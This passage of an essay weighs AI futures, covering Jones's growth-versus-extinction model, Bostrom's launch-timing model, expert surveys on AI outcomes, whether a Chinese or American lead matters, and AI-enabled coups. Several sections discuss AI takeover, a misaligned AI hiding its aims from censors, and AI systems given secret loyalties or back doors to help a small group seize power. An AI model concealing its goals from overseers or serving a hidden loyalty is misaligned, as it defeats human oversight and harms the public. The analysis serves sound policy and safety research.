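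Even an AI takeover is hard to class as better or worse than other futures if the criterion is how much suffering results. Tomasik expects a rogue AI to colonise the galaxy and thinks it would not necessarily care about the suffering of weaker creatures. But he leaves open whether this would cause more suffering than other scenarios, since a human civilisation might colonise the galaxy with just as little concern. He wants more dialogue and less "us-vs.-them" prejudice, and thinks people with many different values could gain from work on AI ethics and policy. He would rather discourage government funding for AI research. A suffering-focused adviser to Washington or Beijing might therefore care less about which of them won than about how the winner would treat animals, prisoners and digital minds.

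### Verdicts that hold under every test

A takeover by AIs that kill everyone and create nothing of value fails all five tests. No humans survive, no valuable successors replace them, nobody receives a share of the gains, nobody has any choices left, and neither country's political system has won. Even Grosof, who doesn't mind whether the beings who flourish are human, would call this future a failure. People who agree on that may still disagree about whether it is the worst possible outcome, since a suffering-focused writer could prefer it to a galaxy full of misery. The agreement also depends on the AIs creating nothing of value. A forecast of only "AI takes over" could describe either this future or one with flourishing successors.

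None of the six futures in the table passes every version of every test. The comfortable civilisation and the future with several bargaining powers come closest, but someone with a linear view of value would reject the comfortable civilisation, and a government that insists on dominance would reject a world of several powers. A universe full of happy people who can still change course would pass more of the tests, but the environmentalists and suffering-focused writers who would leave most of space alone would reject it.

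Many of the reversals come from the words "permanent", "indefinite" and "never". A civilisation that stayed in the solar system for a thousand years and then left would lose about a millionth of a billion-year future. Even on a linear view, that is a small loss unless rivals took the other stars first or the delay put them out of reach. A twenty-year halt could satisfy both MIRI and Byrnes, although some people would die waiting for a cure. Autocracy is the hardest case to limit to a fixed period, because a ruler who is sure of twenty years in power can use that time to extend their rule.

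## What welfare models and surveys have measured

Economists can estimate how much people will pay to avoid a risk of dying, and apply the same trade-off to a technology that might make everyone rich or kill everyone. Other researchers ask people how they expect AI to turn out. Both methods give more definite numbers than philosophical argument does, but the numbers depend heavily on what researchers count and how they word their questions.

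### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year. He supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g of 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a small risk, δ, of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI, and the survivors then live at the resulting standard forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

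e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The factor before the multiplication sign is the chance of survival, and the factor after it is the value of what each survivor consumes. For that value, Jones uses a function common in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1. Being dead has a utility of 0, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The larger γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, however rich people become.

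In Jones's model, it is best to keep running the AI until a year of life is worth g ÷ δ times a year's consumption, where g is the annual growth rate with AI and δ is the annual existential risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth about 6 times a year's consumption. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1%, g ÷ δ is 10, so the AI is worth using for a while. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life climbs towards 10 times a year's consumption.

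With γ = 1, society should stop only after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today and the cumulative chance of extinction has reached one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% cumulative chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is only 5, and society should never start. Jones calls the two risk rates "completely made up", so these results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and do not estimate the right amount of risk.

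He also points out that poor people have more to gain from such a gamble. With γ = 2, the average American should refuse any risk above about 1.7% a year, while someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. Two governments that agreed completely about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to run AI because one had richer citizens, and consumption per person is much lower in China than in the United States.

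In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
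| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little utility when γ is 2. An average American's utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so reaching 7 immediately would justify a one-in-seven risk if consumption would otherwise stay constant. Ordinary growth would raise utility toward 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than greater wealth does. Halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in this model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Someone with γ = 2 who would refuse a 5% risk of extinction in exchange for wealth should accept a 29% risk if AI would also double their lifespan.

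Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy an enormous future. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples. Jones explains why with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year but each lives twice as long, so twice as many people are alive at any time. On the total view of population, that doubles the value of the world, which would justify up to a 50% risk of extinction.

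Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. His model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (TomHoulden, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the model to cover pauses. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden some cases where a pause was best.

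Jones's model measures welfare only by consumption and survival. A permanent autocracy with rich, healthy citizens would therefore score the same as a free society with the same income and death rate.

### Timing for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers when superintelligence should arrive if only people who already exist count. Bostrom's older argument that almost any delay is worth a small gain in safety doesn't hold under this standard, because it depended on the value of future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and a delay would deprive some people now alive of their only chance of a much longer life. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

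In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. Successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that the last century of a very long life is worth as much as the coming century, which most people would doubt. If the value of people's remaining years grew with the square root of their number, the limit would fall to 83%.

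Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk that everyone dies. About 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die during each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a 10% increase that easily justifies the delay. After about nine years, the risk is down to 19% and another year would raise the chance of success by less than 2.5%, so it is best to launch despite the remaining risk.

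The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research makes no progress, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk. This result depends on valuing distant years as highly as near ones. If people discount the future by 3% a year and life after the launch is no better than life now, they should never launch at a 50% risk that research cannot reduce.

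Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%. Research cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 5% a year until the system exists, then 70% a year for a few months, then 25% for a year, and 5% again after that. The best pause before launch is then about 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. Amodei thinks American companies lead by 6 to 12 months, so a pause that long would use up more than their lead. The rates of progress are assumptions, since nobody has yet had such a system to study.

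People would choose different launch dates. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a government that gave priority to the worst off should launch earlier. People who are young and comfortable can wait longer for the risk to fall. The case for delay is also stronger on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living much beyond seventy adds little to a life. He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

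In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it "abhorrent" to argue for speeding up AI in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper does not claim to find the best date all things considered. He deliberately sets aside future generations, and he stresses in the online version that a complete answer would need factors he does not cover. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. But the people now alive, whose interests he measures in years, may care about more than their own survival. Parents usually want their children to have children, and many people would be horrified to learn that humanity would end with them.

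### Scoring more than income and survival

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that familiar economic measures will become less reliable once machines can do most intellectual work. Wages will no longer show what work is worth if machines do it. A very useful digital service may cost almost nothing, and national income will not count most of its benefit. People's choices will also be weaker evidence of what is good for them, because AI systems can create the wants they satisfy.

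Ruan proposes judging AI by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. The things to protect and improve include health, agency (control over one's own life), security, relationships, meaning, the distribution of all these, resilient institutions and a healthy planet. Below some critical level, a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in another. The theory covers humans and the planet, but Ruan would revise it given credible evidence that AI systems can have good or bad lives.

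Ruan deliberately gives no formula and thinks people should first agree on whose lives count, over what period, and who may decide. An invented example shows how much the formula matters. Suppose researchers score two futures from 0 to 1.

| | Comfortable autocracy | Struggling democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Agency | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Security | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Relationships | 0.7 | 0.6 |
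| Meaning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Distribution | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Simple average | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Minimum of 0.3 on everything | Fails | Passes |

The autocracy scores higher on a simple average but lower on the geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, so that one very low score pulls the whole result down. It also fails a rule that sets a minimum for each score. This rule fits Ruan's theory best, but a government could choose a minimum that its own system passes and its rival's fails. Scores for a single year also wouldn't show whether the conditions last. A society that scored 0.6 on agency but whose elections were about to end would need a lower score than one whose elections were secure.

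Some losses may be impossible to include in an average. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) studies rights to autonomy that no quantity of goods can offset. A standard theorem in economics states that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. But redistributing wealth can't make up for the loss of such a right, so the government has to assign the right directly.

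Perrier also describes AI systems whose choices fit one set of preferences in one setting and a different set in another. To decide whether such a system is better off, an institution would need a rule for which set of preferences to use, and the system might be able to influence which setting it was in. Measuring human welfare would pose a similar problem if an AI system could reshape people's preferences. Citizens' survey ratings of their own lives would then be poor evidence of how well an AI-run society served them.

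### What AI researchers predicted in 2023

In the older surveys, AI experts were mostly hopeful but took very bad outcomes seriously. Respondents in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the chance that advanced machine intelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Later surveys offered five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and 2% in the 2019 survey that Zhang and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

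Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ran a much larger survey in October 2023. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, 15% of those they reached. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, gives these figures from 2,704 respondents:

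| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, so the medians together do not describe a typical respondent's forecast. Most researchers were uncertain, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

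Researchers also disagreed about speed. When Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current pace. The question assumed that every project would change speed equally, so the answers do not show whether researchers wanted their own country to slow down alone.

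The wording of the questions changed the results. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause this, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The mean answers to the two questions were 16% and 19%, well above the 9% that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes in general. Some researchers may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or people may simply give larger numbers when a question is only about disaster.

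Questions about dates produced even larger differences. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation came only in 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on the question. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

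These answers date from October 2023, when opinions were already changing quickly. The forecast date for machines that could do every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, which took place only about a year before.

### Experts and the American public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It surveyed all three groups from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their predictions of how AI will affect the United States over the next 20 years.

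| Prediction | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will be better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will be worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

These figures are the percentages of each group who made the prediction, so 57.5% does not mean the experts saw a 57.5% chance of a good outcome. Experts and the public gave nearly the same answer about relationships, but their answers to the overall question differed by more than 15 points. Experts may care less about relationships, or they may expect larger gains elsewhere. For example, 58% of experts thought people would get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the overall question alone. That question also leaves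 out people in other countries, who could lose from changes that benefit Americans.

The panel also predicted how large AI's effect on human society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with the most important technologies of a century, such as electricity, a 24% chance that it would rank with those of a millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. These ranks measure the size of the effect, whether good or bad, so an AI takeover and the end of ageing could both rank with the rise of humans.

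*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had instead asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI most resembled the rapid scenario, and it corrected the wording in its report after a reader objected. A forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

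### When respondents decide what "good" means

Two people who expect the same futures can report different chances of catastrophe because only one of them counts a rich permanent autocracy as a catastrophe. If one reports 10% and the other 50%, a reader could mistake the average of 30% for a compromise between two different forecasts.

Three researchers might also all put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10%, with one thinking of extinction, another of a permanent dictatorship and the third of a world in which people have nothing useful to do. A government could learn almost nothing from their agreement about which danger to prevent. A country worried about extinction might slow AI development, while one worried about a foreign dictatorship might speed it up, and both could cite the same survey. In 2023, 73% of researchers surveyed thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control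 their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, but it is unclear in which of the five kinds of outcome they placed a world where this had happened.

The survey also doesn't assign values to the five kinds of outcome, so whether advanced AI has a positive expected value depends on the values the reader chooses. If the outcomes are worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100, from best to worst, respondents' mean probabilities give an expected value of about +15. If an extremely bad outcome is worth −300 instead, the expected value is about −3.

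The same problem arises when someone applies Jones's model to the survey's estimates. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome is almost exactly at that limit, and their mean of 9% is well over it. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises to 29%, far above both figures. But Jones models the risk that everyone dies, and respondents may have counted milder disasters as extremely bad.

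A better question would describe futures without calling them good or bad. It could ask respondents to assume that machines do nearly all work by 2040, and to divide 100% among these possibilities for the year 2100:

- No humans are alive.
- Humans are alive, but AI systems that nobody can overrule run the economy and the armed forces.
- Humans control AI, but one government or small group dominates the world and nobody can remove it.
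- Humans control AI, several independent powers remain, and most adults can vote out or leave their government.
- None of these.

Researchers could reasonably average these answers, because respondents would be predicting the same events. They could also ask the question twice, once assuming that the United States leads in AI and once assuming that China does. The difference between the two sets of answers would measure how much respondents think the leading country matters. In more detailed versions, researchers would specify how well people live in each future, whether digital minds exist and how others treat them.

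Respondents would then answer separate questions about how good each future is, perhaps using the gambles that define Forethought's scale. For example, they might say how much risk of extinction they would accept to replace permanent rule by one group with a world of several free countries. AI researchers know useful things about whether people will be able to control advanced systems, but they have no special authority on how much freedom is worth, so the questions about value should go to people in many countries.

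Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to use it, so the same survey would also need questions about nearer dates, such as whether, by 2030, any government will let AI systems choose military targets without human approval. Researchers could then learn whose forecasts to trust.

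## Whether a Chinese-led outcome would be worse than an American-led one

Most arguments for an American lead assume that AI controlled by Beijing would be worse for the world than AI controlled by Washington. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked readers of the forum LessWrong to justify that assumption in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025). (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG the United States government.) Tomás B. granted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever power built it, and asked why a foreigner should prefer one to the other. American companies tend to treat the answer as obvious. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead, because AI will soon make repression possible on an unprecedented scale.

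Erich Grunewald, commenting on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, pointed out that hardly anyone gets to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. Comparing a wholly Chinese future with a wholly American one therefore exaggerates what most policies could change. The comparison is still useful if a short lead could become permanent dominance.

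### Ordinary lives under either government

OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, prefers an American lead but expects the average person in a Chinese-led future to live fairly well. OscarD argues that governments police speech because they fear losing power. If superintelligence made rebellion impossible, and everybody knew it, the Party could let people complain and stop only the few who turned violent. A superintelligent planner would also be unlikely to repeat a disaster like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to one of the deadliest famines in history.

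OscarD also argues that China's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans, though deeply tragic, would account for very little of the total value of a future with trillions of people. He gives it so little weight partly because he expects minorities to be assimilated, or to be rare among space settlers and digital minds. But anyone who thinks a people has a right to survive would count their disappearance as one of the worst things about this future. OscarD acknowledges that he takes a fairly utilitarian view, and that a Chinese-led future looks considerably worse to someone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

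His forecast that repression would ease is a guess, and he himself points out that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even once they were secure. He adds that free speech may do people little good if it cannot change anything.

There is much better evidence that governments affect how people live today. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the division of Korea as almost a natural experiment. South Koreans are now more than 20 times as wealthy as North Koreans, whose government runs political prison camps. The essay distinguishes China from North Korea and credits the Chinese Communist Party with replacing Mao's fanaticism with a pragmatic technocracy that lifted a billion people out of poverty. All of this evidence comes from governments that were short of money, afraid of their rivals, or both, so it cannot show how a rich and secure government would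 behave.

### Moral progress and pluralism

OscarD's main objection to a Chinese lead is that the resulting future could be pleasant and still miss most of its potential value. The best futures may depend on moral ideas that nobody has thought of yet, and he thinks a liberal society is more likely to find them and take them seriously than a few Party leaders are. His impression is that most recent moral progress, such as greater concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals, began in the West and spread. He also notes that China came last of 24 large countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP compared with 1.44% in the United States, but he puts little weight on this because the two countries' economies and cultures are very different.

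Readers questioned whether the West deserves this much credit. OscarD observes that the moral theories he favours are more common there, but one reader replied that the theories he probably likes least are too, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal divine punishment. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that an ideology of freedom can coexist with mass violence, pointing to Indonesia, where between 500,000 and a million people were killed in 1965–66 with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's warning against judging Western values by their own success also applies here.

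There is little evidence about which country would treat animals better. Buddhists believed in animal sentience long before the idea became popular in the West, but China has no specific animal welfare law. The United States has such laws but also has vast factory farms. Commenters who tried to compare the two countries by their share of vegetarians disagreed on whether China's was 5% or 14%.

The evidence on what ordinary people think about freedom and equality is better. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* summarised a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used surveys from 87 countries to test whether Asian cultures resist values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. Japan scored higher on these values than the United States or Britain. Once Welzel controlled for education and access to information, the difference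 between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant.

Nothing about Chinese culture seems to rule out a liberal future. OscarD agrees, citing Taiwan as a society with Chinese heritage and democratic institutions. He objects to how China is governed. The Chinese Communist Party does not have to follow public opinion, and its permanent rule could prevent the changes that rising education would otherwise bring. This objection would apply equally to an American government that no longer had to listen to its citizens.

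### Who would share the gains

The LessWrong user sammyboiz thought China would share the wealth from AGI more fairly than America would. American productivity has grown for 50 years while workers' wages have stagnated, and sammyboiz expected AGI to continue the trend, leaving most Americans with at best a basic income and no economic power. In sammyboiz's view, the Chinese Communist Party keeps its capitalists under control and could produce a "fully automated luxury communism".

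Jackson Wagner replied that Xi's record is mixed. Xi has campaigned against inequality and corruption, and boasts, with some exaggeration, of having ended extreme poverty. But Wagner says Xi also opposes "welfarism", Xi's term for generous public healthcare and pensions, which he thinks would make people lazy. In recessions, China has tended to invest in strategic industries such as aerospace and nuclear power rather than support household spending. Xi's government has also restricted video games and told young people to "eat bitterness", or endure hardship. Wagner allows that the government may be avoiding welfare because it fears the cost, so this might change if AI made China much richer.

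America's record is not reassuring either. David Althaus describes the country as highly unequal, with much weaker safety nets than most other liberal democracies. Wagner hopes that voters would demand something new if AI took their jobs, and that the United States might come to pay everyone an income while only pretending to be capitalist. He compares this with China after Mao, which adopted markets while keeping the language of socialism. His argument depends on voters still having power after employers no longer need them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

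Both governments' records are evidence of how they share wealth when it is scarce. But a country that could give everybody an excellent life for 0.1% of its output would face a different choice, and both Xi's dislike of welfare and the American dislike of taxes developed under scarcity.

These arguments are also mostly about how each country would treat its own people, but most of the world is neither American nor Chinese. The United States accepts nearly a million new citizens a year from all over the world, while China accepts almost none, so an AI that served only its own country's members would serve people from more of the world if it were American. On the other hand, as one LessWrong commenter observed, Americans tend to think their values are right for everyone. A Chinese AI might leave foreigners to their own customs, provided they did not threaten China. The commenter preferred American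 values but thought that Americans' belief in their universality made worldwide domination by one power more likely. Someone in Nigeria or Peru might reasonably prefer being neglected by China to having American values forced on them.

### Research on safety and the Party's brakes

The arguments so far assume that somebody can control the AI. OscarD and Wagner think the West is more likely to control it, because Western researchers have done most of the work on how superintelligence could go wrong. Wagner asked where to find China's counterparts to the American and British AI safety institutes, to organisations such as MIRI, and to the employees who had resigned from American labs in protest. Another commenter replied with Concordia AI's 2024 report on Chinese AI safety, and concluded from its summary that people in China do discuss these risks, sometimes including extinction, but much less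 prominently.

More researchers do not guarantee safer systems. In the same thread, a commenter cited tests by Cisco in which DeepSeek's R1 model failed to block any of the harmful prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%. All three did equally badly on prompts about chemical and biological weapons. The models are now old, and refusing harmful requests is different from staying under human control.

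Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that Party leaders are also cautious about AI because they fear someone outside China, or even inside the Party, will use it to take power from them. He thinks they care as much about developing ways to slow or stop AI as about developing AI itself. He expects them to put people in every government agency and company that uses AI, ready to stop it. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek can already shut it down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

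In June 2026, a LessWrong contributor used Shih's account to argue that a Chinese lead might not be much worse than an American one. If the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, a party obsessed with staying in power has a strong motive to prevent it, however bad its other motives. China also seemed more willing to put other goals ahead of speed. It had turned down advanced Nvidia chips to develop its own, and had publicised court rulings protecting workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI. American companies had ignored a well-known 2023 call for a six-month pause.

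Some of this evidence has other explanations. A government that refuses foreign chips may be preparing for a longer race. Patel reminded Shih that after DeepSeek's success, Xi met its founder and told Chinese industry to speed up.

Chinese officials may also be quicker to shut down an AI system over political content than over misalignment. When Patel asked what would make them shut one down, Shih's first example was a flood of AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Censors can see that kind of material, but they might have no reason to intervene if a misaligned AI hid its aims and wrote nothing subversive. An official who did notice a problem might be afraid to report it, and an engineer who warned the public could be punished. Grunewald expects outsiders to learn less about near-disasters in China, and cites the suppression of information about the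 origins of COVID-19. An American engineer has a better chance of alerting the press, though the government might still do nothing.

The size of the Western safety community and the difference in press freedom are well documented. Shih knows Chinese politics well, but he infers his claim about DeepSeek from how other companies work. The further claim that the Party could stop a superintelligence is speculation, as is any claim that Washington could.

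OscarD gives another reason to prefer an American lead, which has little to do with either political system. The United States is ahead now, so if China overtook it, the gap would probably be small and both would be rushing. An American lead could be large enough to allow time for safety work, if American companies chose to use it that way. Centralised control might reduce racing between Chinese companies, but he thinks this effect is fairly weak. He finds it much harder to say which lead would make war more likely, because a country far behind might accept that it had lost or might attack in desperation.

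### Seizing power with AI

For anyone who cares about continuity, the United States starts with an advantage. Grunewald lists voters, courts, a free press and non-profits among the forces that could restrain a reckless government project or stop someone from using AI to take over. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that an autocrat who wants total control mainly has to strengthen existing machinery, while a would-be dictator in a democracy first has to dismantle a system of checks. Historical evidence supports this well. It is less clear whether the checks would work if AI could do the jobs of the people who now operate them.

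*AI-enabled coups* explains that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants and have to keep them loyal. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would not need to win over military officers. Xi's career shows how much work this takes today. Shih told Patel that as a provincial official in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Xi spent an unusual amount of time with military officers and built them a dormitory. Some of them had become generals by the time he came to power, and he promoted them, though he has since purged a few.

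Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three ways in which advanced AI would make a coup easier:

- A workforce of AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law.
- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help in a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

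The people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and Forethought warns that they could succeed even in an established democracy. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three routes they might take: subverting the existing armed forces, building private ones, or winning an election and then using AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last route needs no soldiers at first, and each step could look legal.

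One LessWrong commenter doubted that an AI company could do this. It would need researchers who were all willing to commit a terrible crime, skilled enough to stay ahead of every competitor, and confident that their partners would not exclude them at the last minute. Any one of them could expose the plot. The commenter found it more believable that a chief executive would act alone, through a hidden back door. Another commenter replied that the researchers could themselves be AIs, following an order to make later systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. That reply has become harder to dismiss as AI does more of the work of building its successors.

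Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so any estimate of the risk rests on argument. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers the danger particularly acute in the United States because the leading AI companies are American. It also describes American democracy as strained by polarisation and falling trust in institutions. China has less to lose from a coup, because power there is already concentrated. A coup might replace one unelected leadership with another, or free Xi from his remaining dependence on the Party. The Party's controls could protect it from an ambitious executive or general, but they would not constrain whoever was in charge of them.

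The advantage of American institutions therefore depends on whether they last through the transition. Wagner points out that elections give Americans several chances to change course before anything becomes permanent, but the number of chances depends on when that happens. If someone gained permanent control before November 2028, Americans would have no presidential election beforehand in which to object.

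### Whether the winner matters at all

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written while Biden was president, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who worry about who wins are usually inconsistent. No country changed the balance of power by getting electricity or cars first. Edison and Ford got rich, and every developed country soon had both technologies. The interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* also compares AI to electricity. If AI is like these technologies, a country that falls two years behind will have slightly worse AI for a while, and can catch up or steal what it needs.

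The exception is a singularity, in which a six-month lead in AI might become an overwhelming technological advantage overnight. Alexander thinks it very unlikely that anyone could keep control of an AI that improved so fast. But if someone did, he doubts that today's politics would matter much afterwards. He argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against someone who controlled such an AI. There would also be so much wealth that disputes over how to divide it would matter much less. Any ruler who was not "actively a sadist" could let everyone enjoy the results, and Alexander thinks that Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet this standard.

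A few questions would remain, such as when people may have children, who gets the nearest stars, and whether people may alter their own brains to feel constant pleasure. Alexander is willing to leave these to the National People's Congress, the American constitution or Meta's corporate charter. He does not think changing which of them decides is worth any reduction in humanity's chance of survival.

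This argument is strong for someone who wants people to be safe and comfortable, but much weaker for someone whose view of value is linear, because most of the value then depends on questions that Alexander leaves to the winner. Liberal pluralists would object that people who live well only because their ruler permits it still cannot remove the ruler.

His explanation of the camps may also be too simple. Governments repress people out of fear of revolt, but also because they believe it is right. Althaus argues that as scarcity recedes, people will disagree less about practical matters such as creating jobs and more about what they value for its own sake. Abundance does not settle those disagreements, and a fanatic may be unwilling to compromise on them. A rich enough fanatic could also act on beliefs that he can now only talk about.

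### Support for eternal punishment

Alexander's low standard is less reassuring the more people would want to hurt others if they had nothing to lose by it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It asked, for instance, whether we should create hell if it did not exist, so that all evil people would suffer extremely forever. In two other questions, it asked whether respondents wanted, or would create, a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

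Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with one of these statements, separately chose "forever" as the right length for such punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Depending on the statement, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans met all three conditions. The Chinese figures are higher even though most people in China are atheist or agnostic. This counts against the idea that a Western-led future would be more dangerous because more Westerners believe in hell.

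The data have serious problems. The researchers kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or gave percentages that made no sense together. Many of the remaining respondents still contradicted themselves. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement on its own.

| Answer | United States and Britain | China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
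|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| We should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% |
| Punishment should last forever | 18–19% | 32–43% |

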